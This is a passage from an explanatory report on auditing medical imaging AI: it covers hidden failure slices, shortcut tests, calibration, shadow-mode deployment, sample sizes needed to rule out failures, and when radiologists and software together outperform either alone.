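Halimi and colleagues, who work at the X-ray software company AZmed, have a more basic objection to slice discovery. Training makes a network ignore variation that doesn't help with its task, such as small differences in sharpness or scanner noise. If one of those differences causes the errors, it may be missing from the network's embeddings, and then no clustering of the embeddings can recover it.

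Halimi and colleagues instead measured the image itself, using a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Broad waves make up the general shape of the chest, while fine ones carry edges, texture and noise. For each X-ray, the team averaged the strength of the waves at each level of fineness to get a short profile. They then clustered X-rays whose profiles had a similar shape, whatever their overall strength, and pooled clusters of fewer than ten images into one group of outliers.

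The model's AUC varied more between these clusters than between random groups with the same sizes and mix of sick and healthy patients, in some cases nearly twice as much. The model usually performed worst on the outliers. Across three findings and three outside collections, their AUC was below the overall figure in seven of nine tests, by as much as 0.209, and slightly above it in the other two. The group with an AUC of 0.645 seems to have been one of these outlier pools, because the overall AUC in that test was 0.835 and the reported drop for its outliers was 0.190.

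An outlier pool is hard to act on because its images may have little in common beyond being unlike all the others. Halimi and colleagues couldn't explain the differences by how the images looked or who the patients were, so a hospital could flag such images but couldn't tell its radiologists what kind of patient to watch for. They also don't report the size of the pool, and an AUC from a few dozen images can be far off by chance.

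They argued the objection but didn't test it, since they never ran embedding-based slice discovery on the same images. The objection applies most directly to methods that use the embedding of the model under test. BioMedCLIP will have blind spots too, but they may not be the same as that model's. Spectral profiles take little computation, so an auditor who has already done slice discovery can try them with little extra effort.

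### Testing for shortcuts

If an audit suggests that a model relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax, the most direct test is to change the drain and leave the disease alone. An auditor can paint the drain out of an X-ray and run the model again. If the pneumothorax score falls from 0.9 to 0.4 although the lung is still collapsed, the drain accounted for much of the original score. The auditor can also paste a drain onto a healthy chest and see whether the score rises. Clumsy editing can itself change the score, so a sensible control is to edit a patch of the same size elsewhere in the image.

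Editing an image doesn't work well for a cue that is spread over the whole image, like a scanner's noise pattern. Scanning the same patient on two machines within an hour would give a cleaner comparison, because the disease would have no time to change. This is reasonable with ultrasound or MRI, but the extra radiation makes it hard to justify for CT.

When nobody can alter the cue, an auditor can choose test cases in which it points to the wrong diagnosis. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, used such a test to compare methods for removing shortcuts. They picked training X-rays so that 95% of the men and 5% of the women had a pleural effusion. A network could do well by recognizing the patient's sex. They tested the network on the ordinary test images, on a set with no link between sex and effusion, and on a set with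 the link reversed.

| Training method | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, no link | AUC, reversed link | Sex read correctly from the effusion features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

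Rebalancing shows the network the rare combinations more often. The distance-correlation and mutual-information methods split the network's internal summary of the image into one part for effusion and another for sex and penalize any statistical dependence between the two. Adversarial training pushes the network towards features from which a second classifier can't recover the patient's sex.

The standard network did worse than chance when the link was reversed, with an AUC of 0.46, but its ordinary score of 0.79 would have looked only mediocre. An audit by sex might not have exposed the problem either. In the reversed test, about nine in ten of the pairs behind the AUC compare a woman who has an effusion with a man who doesn't, and those are the pairs on which the shortcut misleads the network. When there is no link, only about a quarter of pairs are like that, and half compare two people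 of the same sex. Together, the two scores imply that the network's AUC within a single sex averaged roughly 0.9, so a hospital that calculated the AUC separately for men and women could have seen two good figures. Sensitivity at a fixed threshold would have been more revealing, because a network that had learned to associate effusion with men would miss more of the women who had one.

A common mistake in shortcut testing is to assume that a model *relies* on any information it *encodes*. An auditor who can read a patient's sex, or the make of scanner, from a model's internal features has shown only that the model encodes it, not that the model uses it to make the diagnosis. The last column of the table shows that after rebalancing alone, sex could still be read correctly 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet this network did almost as well on the reversed test as the networks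 with hardly any trace of sex left.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, found a starker example of the difference between encoding a patient's sex and relying on it for diagnosis. They trained one network on X-rays in which nearly all the women and almost none of the men had an effusion, and another on balanced data. A simple classifier could tell men from women using the internal features of either network, with an AUC of 0.924 for the biased one and 0.909 for the balanced one. But the biased network was far less accurate on the group it diagnosed worst. Brown and colleagues (2023) found the same gap between encoding and reliance in clinical tasks.

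To measure reliance, Achara and colleagues developed a method called OSCAR, which compares the model under test with two other networks. One was trained on balanced data to make the same diagnosis, and the other was trained to predict the sensitive attribute, in this case sex. For each network, a standard technique produces heat maps of the parts of the image that most affected the output. OSCAR divides the maps into regions, ranks the regions by importance and combines the rankings across the test set. It then checks whether the same regions are important to both the model under test and the sex predictor, after discounting what both share with the balanced network.

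For one type of network trained on the biased X-rays, this correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92. It fell towards zero as the researchers added more patients who broke the pattern, so it seems to track how much the network depends on the shortcut. But the resulting map wasn't very specific, with the signal spread across the chest, perhaps partly because of the shadow of breast tissue. When Achara and colleagues used the map to turn down the suspect regions, accuracy in the worst-served group rose from 26% to 30% in one type of network and fell from 35% to 33% in another.

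OSCAR needs roughly aligned images, a particular attribute to suspect, and enough of the training data to build two more networks. A developer could meet these conditions, but a hospital testing a finished product usually couldn't. The hospital could still put together a reversed test set from its own archive if it has enough patients who don't fit the pattern.

Each of these tests checks for a shortcut that someone already suspects. Müller and Berens studied one known shortcut per dataset, and they warn that a model that can no longer use one shortcut may switch to another, as DeGrave and colleagues had noted about COVID-19 models. A developer who removes a shortcut should therefore repeat the whole search on the corrected model.

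### Checking whether confidence falls when the model is wrong

No search will find every failure, so it matters whether the model at least becomes less sure of itself when it goes wrong. The basic check is *calibration*, or how well the scores match the actual share of patients with the disease. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which groups patients by score, averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

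ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |share diseased in group b − average score in group b|

where n_b is the number of patients in group b and n is the total. An ECE of zero means that the scores can be read as probabilities, on average.

That average can mislead like any other. Suppose 100 patients get a score of 0.8 and 80 of them have a pneumothorax, so the model is perfectly calibrated at that score. If 50 of the patients have a chest drain and 48 of those 50 have a pneumothorax, then only 32 of the 50 without a drain have a pneumothorax, which is 64% rather than 80%. The auditor has to repeat the calibration check in every subgroup, including any found by slice discovery.

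Another option is to look for unfamiliar images. A program can measure how far a new image's embedding lies from those of the training images and flag the image if the distance is large. But unfamiliar images aren't always the ones a model gets wrong. Halimi and colleagues tried a well-known method of this kind, published by Lee and colleagues in 2018, in the same nine tests they used for their spectral outliers. The model did worse than usual on the flagged images in five tests and better than usual in four.

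A hospital can also let the model *abstain*, answering only when it is confident and leaving the other cases to readers. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes how Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and her colleagues tried this on 41,469 past mammography examinations from the Dutch screening programme. They used half of the examinations to set the thresholds and half to test the system. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's average score for the most suspicious region. Entropy is highest when the score is near 50% and lowest when it is near 0 or 100%.

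The model was certain about 38% of the examinations. Its AUC was 0.96 on those and 0.87 on the rest, so its confidence was informative. But abstention can't catch a silent failure, which by definition comes with high confidence. In one such case, the system was certain and would have sent home a 52-year-old woman with an early breast cancer, visible as small calcium deposits. The first radiologist had also called her mammogram normal, but the second had not, so the programme found the cancer. It was the only screen-detected cancer in the test that the combined system would have missed because of the model.

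Verboom told AuntMinnie that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations that the model handed over (*Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*). These examinations more often came from younger women with dense breasts, so abstention would benefit some groups of women less than others. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* notes that all the data came from a single screening unit with one manufacturer's machines. Another hospital would therefore have to set and test its own thresholds.

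Researchers presented a softer version of the idea at the RSNA's 2026 conference. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that places each mammogram in one of three zones. Radiologists can trust the model's positive result in one zone and its negative result in another. In the uncertain zone, the system advises them to rely on their own judgement. Average sensitivity was 95% with this guidance, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without help, although the summary at the top of the article gives the first figure as 93%.

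These are striking numbers, but I would be wary of them.

Hall does not say how many readers or mammograms the study included. When readers had no help, their negative readings were correct only 66.4% of the time, compared with more than 99% in ordinary screening, so a large share of the women in the study must have had cancer. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly between the three ways of reading, but a small study could easily miss a real rise in false alarms. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, called for larger reader studies and for validation in more varied screening populations.

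### Running the model in shadow mode

All the checks so far use past images that somebody selected and prepared. In *shadow mode*, the hospital runs the model on cases as they arrive but hides its output from the readers, so it can't affect anyone's care.

This can expose faults that no archive would contain. For instance, the scanner may send the software the wrong series of images, or the model may reject X-rays from a portable machine whose images were not in the test set. The hospital also learns how many alerts the model would raise in a normal week, and how many would be correct at the local rate of disease.

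Scoring the model is slower, because the true diagnoses aren't known yet. To save time, hospitals often compare its output with the radiologists' reports and have an expert review only the disagreements. Suppose that 30 patients in a month of head scans have a bleed, the radiologists miss two, the model misses three, and one of those patients is on both lists. The expert will find two of the model's misses and one of the radiologists', but not the patient both missed, because that scan produced no disagreement. To find such cases, the hospital has to follow up patients or have an expert reread a random sample of the scans on which the radiologist and the model agreed.

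### Failures that none of these checks is designed to find

If a model shares the habitual mistakes of whoever supplied the reference standard, those mistakes are counted as correct in every subgroup and cluster. Only better evidence, such as a CT scan or a later diagnosis, can expose them.

A shortcut can also work at every hospital used for testing. If doctors everywhere treat a large pneumothorax with a drain, data from other hospitals will contain the same link between drain and diagnosis as the training data. A model that relies on the drain would then score well in external validation, and an auditor would think to test for this only if they already suspected drains.

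Other failures arise only after testing, for example when a hospital replaces a scanner or starts sending a different kind of patient for scans, or when the manufacturer updates the software.

These checks also cannot show how radiologists will read scans once they see the model's output. A radiologist might catch most of the model's misses when working alone, but accept many of them after the software has marked the scan as normal. Even shadow mode, the most realistic of these tests, cannot measure this effect because it hides the output from radiologists.

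## How many cases it takes to rule a failure out

When a hospital runs all of these checks and finds nothing wrong, how much it should trust that result depends largely on how many cases of each kind the test contained. For uncommon kinds of disease, that number is often tiny.

### How an average hides a weak subgroup

Suppose a mammography model finds 90% of most cancers but only 40% of an uncommon kind that accounts for 5% of them. Its overall sensitivity is

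0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5%

In a test with 60 cancers, a model that found 90% of every kind would catch 54 on average, and this one would catch 52.5. Luck easily outweighs a difference of one and a half cancers. Researchers usually express the effect of luck as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that about 95 of every 100 repeated tests would give a range containing the true value. Here it is roughly

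87.5% ± 1.96 × √(0.875 × 0.125 / 60) = 87.5% ± 8.4 points

The test can't distinguish a sensitivity of 80% from one of 95%. Reducing the margin of error to 2.5 percentage points would take about 670 cancers, and the result would still be only weak evidence that the model's sensitivity was slightly below 90%, without showing where it was worse. The FDA requires manufacturers to report confidence intervals when they submit a device, according to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), but an interval around the average doesn't describe any subgroup.

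Comparisons between models also have too few cases. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) found that the median test set in the papers it examined had 500 images. Convincing evidence that one model is one percentage point more accurate than another would require at least eight times as many.

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for how badly a subgroup could do behind a given average. The worst case arises when the model is perfect on everyone else:

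lowest subgroup sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / subgroup's share of cases

They applied it to Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84% across the studies they collected. Women made up 47% of the patients, so its sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group with 14% of the cases, it could be zero. The published averages can't rule out sensitivities this low, though nobody is suggesting that the product is that bad. Only 77 of the 545 validation studies in the review gave both results and patient numbers for any grouping by sex, age or ethnicity.

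Many of the other studies were too small to fill the gap. Walston and colleagues calculated that measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 139 patients with the disease in each group. Of 21 sets of X-rays used to test tuberculosis software, 14 probably had too few patients to compare men with women, who are about the largest subgroups a test can have. For a subgroup with 5% of the cases, the same precision would take nearly 2,800 patients with tuberculosis in total.

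### What a clean result leaves open

Testing uncommon cancers separately stops the average from hiding the model's performance on them, but it leaves very few cases. If 0.6% of women have cancer, 10,000 screening mammograms contain 60 cancers, and a subgroup that makes up 5% of those cancers has three cases. Suppose the model catches all three.

If its true miss rate in this subgroup is p, the model catches any one case with probability 1 − p, and n unrelated cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual limit is the miss rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

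(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For three cases, p is 63%. This is an upper limit on the miss rate, which may well be close to zero. But catching three out of three doesn't rule out that the model misses most cancers of this kind. The model in the earlier example, which misses 60% of them, would catch all three about once in 16 attempts.

The *rule of three* is a shortcut for estimating p. Taking logarithms of the equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. The rule doesn't work for very small samples, since three cases would give a useless limit of 100%. Browne, in a comment on *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, suggested 3/(n + 1.7), which gives 64% for three cases.

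The rule is familiar elsewhere in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists also use the rule for subgroups such as age bands.

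For the uncommon breast cancers, the numbers are:

| Cases caught without a miss | Highest miss rate not ruled out | Rule of three | Screening mammograms needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 33,000 |
| 29 | 9.8% | 10.3% | 97,000 |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% | 197,000 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 997,000 |

To rule out a miss rate above 10%, a model must therefore be tested on 29 of these cancers and miss none. A test set that includes 29 of them needs about 580 cancers of all kinds, and so about 97,000 mammograms. That is slightly fewer than the number of women in MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening.

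Even that may be optimistic, because a good model will often miss at least one case. If its true miss rate is 5%, it has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. An auditor who wants to allow one miss and still exclude a miss rate above 10% needs 46 cases, or about 153,000 mammograms. Checking many subgroups also makes it more likely that a failing one will pass by chance. Among 20 subgroups that each had a true miss rate of 10%, about one would pass the 29-case test.

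Real studies rarely get near these numbers. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested a Google model on past mammograms from 45,602 women at two centres in London. Readers had found 352 cancers at screening, so a subgroup with 5% of those cancers would have about 18. Even if the model caught all 18, its true miss rate in that subgroup could still be 15%.

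The study was too small to settle whether the model is a weaker second reader on images from Siemens machines. Sensitivity on those images was 5.7 percentage points lower with the model as second reader than with two human readers. The group included only 35 cancers, so the gap amounts to two of them, and the confidence interval ran from 14.3 points worse to no difference. A real weakness is plausible because only 0.9% of the model's training images came from Siemens machines. Siemens makes about 16% of the machines in the national screening programme, so a real gap would affect many women.

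Some statisticians object that a limit of 63% ignores what people already know. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for combining the new cases with existing information, and a model that finds 90% of other cancers probably doesn't miss most of this kind. Suppose an auditor treats that record as equivalent to ten earlier cases from the subgroup, nine caught and one missed. A standard Bayesian calculation then puts the limit at 28% before the model reads any of the three new cases and at 22% after it catches all three. Nearly all of the reassurance therefore comes from assuming that the subgroup resembles other cancers, which is what the auditor wanted to test.

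### When the reference standard misses the disease

This arithmetic is valid only if someone knows which patients had the disease. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied. Readers can judge a report of zero misses the same way, by asking how thoroughly researchers looked for missed cases.

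The big public chest X-ray collections, including NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, take their labels mainly from written reports, according to *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset*. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* notes that radiologists overlook some findings and leave others out of their reports because they don't matter to the patient's immediate care. For *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise* (2020), four doctors rechecked random images from two of the collections and put the accuracy of the labels at 65% to 80%.

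Suppose 100 patients have a lung nodule and the radiologists' reports mention 80 of them. A model finds 76 of those 80, but only 4 of the 20 that the radiologists missed. Its true sensitivity is 80%, but scoring it against the reports gives 95% and counts the four extra nodules as false alarms. That score doesn't measure how well the model finds nodules that radiologists miss, which matters most to a hospital that bought it for that purpose.

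Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. If 5% of the patients labeled diseased are actually healthy, a flawless model has only a 23% chance of passing the 29-case test.

Screening programmes have better records, but the records still have gaps. In the Danish study *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, women flagged only by the model had no further tests, because the researchers were working with old images. Some of these women may have had cancers that doctors didn't diagnose during the study's follow-up, and the model's correct flags would then count as errors.

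Warren and colleagues' data show how much measured sensitivity depends on the reference standard. For every cancer the programme found at screening, at least one of the two human readers had recalled the woman before any disagreements were resolved. That gives a sensitivity of 100% by definition, since a programme can't find a cancer at screening unless a reader recalls the woman. Following the women for 39 months added 136 interval cancers (those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one) and 235 found at the next screening round. Against all 723 cases, the same readers' sensitivity was 55.7%.

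That lower figure isn't the readers' true sensitivity either, because some of the later cancers would have been invisible or not yet present at the earlier screen. To separate these from real misses, someone has to review the earlier images.

### The Swiss interval cancers

In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues studied a screening programme in eastern Switzerland. They gave three experienced radiologists the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers, mixed with 90 normal ones, without saying which were which. If any of the three saw something suspicious, the group discussed the case and decided whether the woman should have had more tests.

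iCAD's ProFound AI scored the same images from 0 to 100. It could process only 119 of the 242 interval-cancer mammograms because it wasn't compatible with some of the older machines. In retrospect, the radiologists judged that 37 of those 119 cancers were potentially missed and 82 had no visible abnormalities.

This division depends on judgement. At least one of the three radiologists had given a suspicious grade to 42 of the 82 cases before the group made its decision. If the radiologists had been told where each cancer later appeared, they would probably have moved some cases into the "missed" group.

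The software gave a score of 50 or more to 19 of the 37 potentially missed cancers and to 11 of the other 82. Subelack and colleagues take the 11 as a sign that it can pick up some cancers that radiologists can't see. The evidence for this is weak, because 11 of 82 is 13.4%, the same share that scored that high in the manufacturer's reference group of women without breast cancer. The researchers also had no record of where the cancers were, so they couldn't check whether the software had marked the right place. That check matters because Warren and colleagues found that Google's model flagged 27% of women with interval cancers but marked the correct spot in only 16%.

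The result for the 37 is more convincing, and it suggests that software could catch some cancers that readers overlook. But the number of failures depends on which cancers count. At a threshold of 50, the software missed 18 cancers if only the 37 count and 89 if all 119 do. In a test that counted only cancers found at screening, none of these would count as misses, because all 119 women would be recorded as healthy.

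Tests of that last kind are common. Of 13 studies in the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, six reported only screen-detected cancers, but the review elsewhere lists 11 as including interval cancers, so the count is uncertain. Counting interval cancers also lets a smaller test provide the same information. In *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, cancer prevalence was 0.64% to 0.71% in studies that counted only screen-detected cancers, and 0.71% to 1.22% in those that added interval cancers. At a prevalence of 1.22%, the 29-case test would need about 48,000 mammograms instead of 97,000.

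### Collecting the rare cases on purpose

A hospital can search pathology archives for 29 cancers of the uncommon kind instead of waiting for 97,000 mammograms. A test set with extra disease cases is called *enriched*. The zero-failure limit works just as well on these cases, provided they are typical of their kind.

Oversampling uncommon cancers distorts the overall sensitivity, however. In a test on 100 ordinary cancers and 100 uncommon ones, the model from the start of this section would find about 90 of the first group and 40 of the second, for a sensitivity of 65%. Weighting the two groups by their real shares, 95% and 5%, corrects the figure to 87.5%.

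A harder problem is that selection rules can exclude the patients on whom a model would fail. The reader study *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used 129 cancers and 129 benign lesions to get more precise results, but accepted only solid lesions of at least 5 mm with a definitive diagnosis. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* left out women with implants or earlier breast surgery, and images of poor technical quality. Such rules make the comparison cleaner, but a hospital can't apply the results to the excluded women.

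Even a test set of readers' mistakes can leave out some kinds of mistake. The 2019 study *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* included 90 mammograms on which radiologists had missed a cancer. Each showed something that reviewers later considered worth acting on, so cancers like the 82 in Switzerland could not have qualified.

An auditor can only enrich a test set with kinds of case someone has thought of. Slice discovery can suggest more, but it also needs enough examples to find a pattern. A kind nobody has thought of will appear only in an unselected group of patients, and only as often as it occurs naturally. Warren and colleagues, who had too few cases to study detailed ethnic groups, recommend using enriched test sets alongside representative ones. A kind of cancer that made up 1% of their 723 cases would have appeared about seven times, and catching all seven would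 still be consistent with a miss rate as high as 35%.

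## When a reader and a model together beat either alone

No test of a practical size can rule out every weakness in a model, so hospitals depend on a reader to catch its errors. This works only if the reader and the model make different mistakes and the reader knows when to rely on the model's output.

*Complementarity* means that a reader and a model together do better than either does alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) contrasts this with an easier standard, which is that a person does better with AI advice than without it. A person who is less accurate than the model can meet the easier standard by accepting all of its advice, but then it's unclear why the person is involved at all, except for legal or ethical reasons. The readers in the prostate MRI study described earlier met the easier standard, because their AUC rose with a model's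 help. That rise doesn't show whether the model alone would have done better still.

### The condition for finding more disease

Suppose the reader sees the model's output and makes the final call. Let s be the model's sensitivity, a the chance that the reader accepts a correct flag, and r the chance that the reader finds disease the model missed. The pair's sensitivity is

s·a + (1 − s)·r

The model alone would find a share s, so the pair beats it only if

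(1 − s)·r > s·(1 − a)

To improve on the model's sensitivity, the reader has to add more cases than they wrongly dismiss. Suppose 1,000 patients have the disease and a model with 90% sensitivity flags 900 of them and misses 100. If r is 0.40, the reader finds 40 of those 100. The pair then beats the model only if the reader wrongly dismisses fewer than 40 of the 900 correct flags, which means that a must exceed about 0.956. Even if the reader accepted 94% of the correct flags, the pair would find 886 cases, fewer than the 900 the model finds alone.

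A better model is harder for the pair to beat, because it misses fewer findings that the reader could add and raises more correct flags that the reader could reject by mistake. The table shows the share of correct flags the reader must accept for the pair to match the model.

| Model's sensitivity | Reader finds 20% of its misses | Reader finds 40% | Reader finds 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91.4% | 82.9% | 74.3% |
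| 80% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| 90% | 97.8% | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| 95% | 98.9% | 97.9% | 96.8% |

The pair also has to beat the reader alone, which is usually easier. Suppose that a reader without the model would find 750 of the 900 cases the model flags and 50 of the 100 it misses, for a sensitivity of 80%. With the model, the same reader accepts 850 of the correct flags but finds only 40 of the missed cases, because the lack of a flag is reassuring. Together they find 890 cases, more than the reader alone (800) but fewer than the model alone (900).

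### The condition for raising fewer false alarms

Healthy patients have a matching condition. Let t be the model's specificity, b the chance that the reader agrees when the model correctly calls a patient healthy, and d the chance that the reader dismisses a false flag. The pair's specificity is t·b + (1 − t)·d, and it beats the model's only if

(1 − t)·d > t·(1 − b)

With 1,000 healthy patients and a specificity of 90%, the model raises 100 false alarms. If a reader dismisses half of them, the pair raises fewer false alarms than the model alone only if the reader adds fewer than 50 among the other 900 patients. The reader must therefore clear more than about 94.4% of those 900 (b > 0.944).

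A reader can easily meet one of the two conditions by giving up on the other. A reader who accepts every flag and adds findings will raise sensitivity but won't remove any false alarms. If the reader only rejects flags, specificity will rise, but they can't catch any disease the model missed. To improve both, the reader has to tell correct flags from false ones and also spot some of the disease the model didn't flag.

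A pair that finds more disease than the model but raises more false alarms hasn't clearly beaten it. The hospital could make the same trade by lowering the model's threshold, without involving a reader. A fair comparison measures which finds more disease when the threshold is set so that the model alone has the same specificity as the pair.

### When the reader and the model miss the same cases

The value of r, the share of the model's misses that the radiologist finds, depends on how much their misses overlap, which can't be determined from their two sensitivities alone. In Curtis Langlotz's lung-nodule example, the model misses 50 of every 1,000 nodules and the radiologist misses 100. If the misses are unrelated, the radiologist will find 45 of the model's 50, so r is 0.90. If the radiologist also misses all 50, r is zero.

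A reader and a model are likely to miss some of the same cases, because a faint fracture or a nodule behind the heart is hard for anyone to see. Training can increase this overlap, because a model that learned from radiologists' reports may have learned their habitual omissions. The overlap can be smaller when a model uses a shortcut, such as looking for a chest drain to detect pneumothorax, because a radiologist has a fair chance of spotting an untreated case that the model missed. So r can be high for one failure mode and close to zero for another in the same product.

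The less accurate of two products can be the better choice if the reader catches more of its misses. Suppose the reader accepts 97% of correct flags from either product. Product A has a sensitivity of 90%, but the reader finds only 20% of its misses, so the pair reaches 89.3%. Product B has a sensitivity of 85%, but its misses are more obvious to a person. If the reader finds 70% of them, the pair reaches 93%, though a hospital that compared only the products' own sensitivities would buy A.

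### The Northwell aneurysm study

A brain aneurysm is a weak section of artery wall that bulges. It may never cause trouble, but if it bursts, the bleeding can be fatal. Doctors look for aneurysms with CT angiography, a CT scan taken after injecting a dye that makes the blood vessels visible.

Northwell Health, a large US hospital network, ran aneurysm software from the company Aidoc on 3,856 of these scans in shadow mode, with its output hidden from the radiologists, and published the results in September 2026. When the software and a radiologist's report disagreed, independent neuroradiologists reviewed the images and decided which was right (Russo, *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans*).

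The software's sensitivity was 84.6% and the radiologists' was 71.8%. The software found 55 aneurysms missing from the radiologists' reports but raised 46 false alarms. The radiologists found 30 aneurysms the software missed. When the radiologists reported an aneurysm, they were right 92.7% of the time (their positive predictive value), compared with 78.2% for the software, according to Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026).

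If 30 missed aneurysms are 15.4% of the total, there were 195 aneurysms. The radiologists and the software found 110 of the same ones, which means the software found 165 in all and the radiologists found 140. The predictive values imply 46 false alarms from the software and 11 from the radiologists.

News reports differ on whether the 55 are aneurysms, cases or scans, which matters because one scan can show several aneurysms. The numbers fit well if they are scans. There were 142 disagreements, made up of 101 findings from the software alone, 30 correct findings from the radiologists alone and the radiologists' 11 false alarms. That is 3.7% of 3,856 scans, in line with the reported agreement of more than 96%.

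A hospital could combine the two sets of findings in several ways. It could act whenever either set includes an aneurysm, or only when both do. It could also *adjudicate*, which means having an expert reread every scan on which the two sets differ.

| Rule | Known aneurysm scans found (of 195) | False alarms | Scans reread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 140 | 11 | 0 |
| Software alone | 165 | 46 | 0 |
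| Act on either | 195 | 57 | 0 |
| Act only on both | 110 | 0 | 0 |
| Adjudicate, expert always right | 195 | 0 | 142 |
| Adjudicate, expert right 90% of the time | 187 | 6 | 142 |

Acting only on findings that the radiologists and the model agree on looks like a poor rule here, because it discards 30 aneurysms the radiologists had already found to avoid 11 false alarms. Acting on findings from either one catches the most aneurysms but keeps the false alarms from both. Adjudication does best but requires rereading about one scan in 27. Its score is perfect by definition, because the experts who settled the disagreements also supplied the reference standard. The last row assumes the expert can make mistakes and is probably closer to what a hospital would get.

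Rereading only the 101 scans that the software alone had flagged would take less work, and slightly more than half of those scans had an aneurysm. The yield depended heavily on the type of patient. *AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the software added 18 aneurysms and 7 false alarms among inpatients, but only 4 aneurysms among outpatients, where it added more false alarms than aneurysms.

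Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, the study's lead author, said the radiologists and the software "achieved better results than either could alone," but this combined result was calculated afterwards. No radiologist in the study saw the software's flags, so none could accept or reject them.

The counts show how well radiologists would have to use the software's flags. If they kept all 140 of their own correct findings, they would need to accept at least 26 of the software's 55 extra ones to find more aneurysms than the software. They could accept up to 34 of its 46 false flags and still raise fewer false alarms than it did. Both requirements are lenient, so outperforming the software alone looks achievable. But radiologists alone raised only 11 false alarms. To raise fewer than that as well, they would have to reject every false flag and also drop some of their own false findings because the software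 had not flagged the scan.

Experiments that did show readers the output of aneurysm software have had mixed results. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, Di Noto and colleagues (2025) tested a model for MRI scans of the brain's arteries. According to JoVE's summary, the model improved neither the radiologists' performance nor their reading times on 100 test cases. But the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging describes a CT study by Zhuo and colleagues in which AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.881 for junior readers and from 0.853 to 0.895 for senior ones.

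It's also unclear how much patients would gain from the additional findings. Many of the 55 were among the smallest aneurysms in the study. Goldberg-Stein points out that an aneurysm's risk depends on its shape and location as well as its size, so some small ones may matter. Most people would be monitored rather than have surgery. The study didn't follow patients to see whether earlier detection prevented any bleeds.

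### Aneurysms that both missed

The experts reviewed only the scans on which the radiologist and the software disagreed, so a scan counted as healthy if both had missed an aneurysm on it. The 195 aneurysms therefore include only those that at least one of them found, which is why acting on a finding from either appears to catch 100% of them.

*Capture-recapture*, a method that ecologists use to count animals, gives a rough idea of how many are missing. An ecologist catches and marks some fish, puts them back, and later makes a second catch. If two-thirds of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, the second catch probably contains about two-thirds of all the fish in the lake. At Northwell, the radiologists found 110 of the software's 165 aneurysm scans, which is two-thirds. If they found the same share of all aneurysm scans, their 140 implies a total of

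140 × 165 / 110 = 210

That is 15 more than the known 195. With 210 as the total, sensitivity falls to 79% for the software, 67% for the radiologists and 93% for acting on either. The software would still have added 39% to the radiologists' detections, because that figure is 55 divided by 140 and doesn't depend on the total.

The estimate assumes that the software and the radiologists make errors independently. If some aneurysms are hard for both, the true number missed by both is higher. Suppose 100 of the aneurysm scans are easy, and the software finds 90% of them and the radiologists 80%. If errors on these scans are independent, both find 72, the software alone finds 18, the radiologists alone find 8, and both miss 2. Subtracting these from the published counts leaves the harder scans, of which both found 38, the software alone found 37 and the radiologists alone found 22. The same method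 gives 37 × 22 / 38, or about 21 harder scans missed by both. The total missed by both is then about 23 rather than 15, with the same published counts. A sharper divide between easy and hard cases would raise the total further.

The estimate of 15 could also be too high. If the software is especially good at finding small aneurysms and radiologists at finding some other kind, fewer than 15 would be missed by both. The published counts aren't enough to tell which is true.

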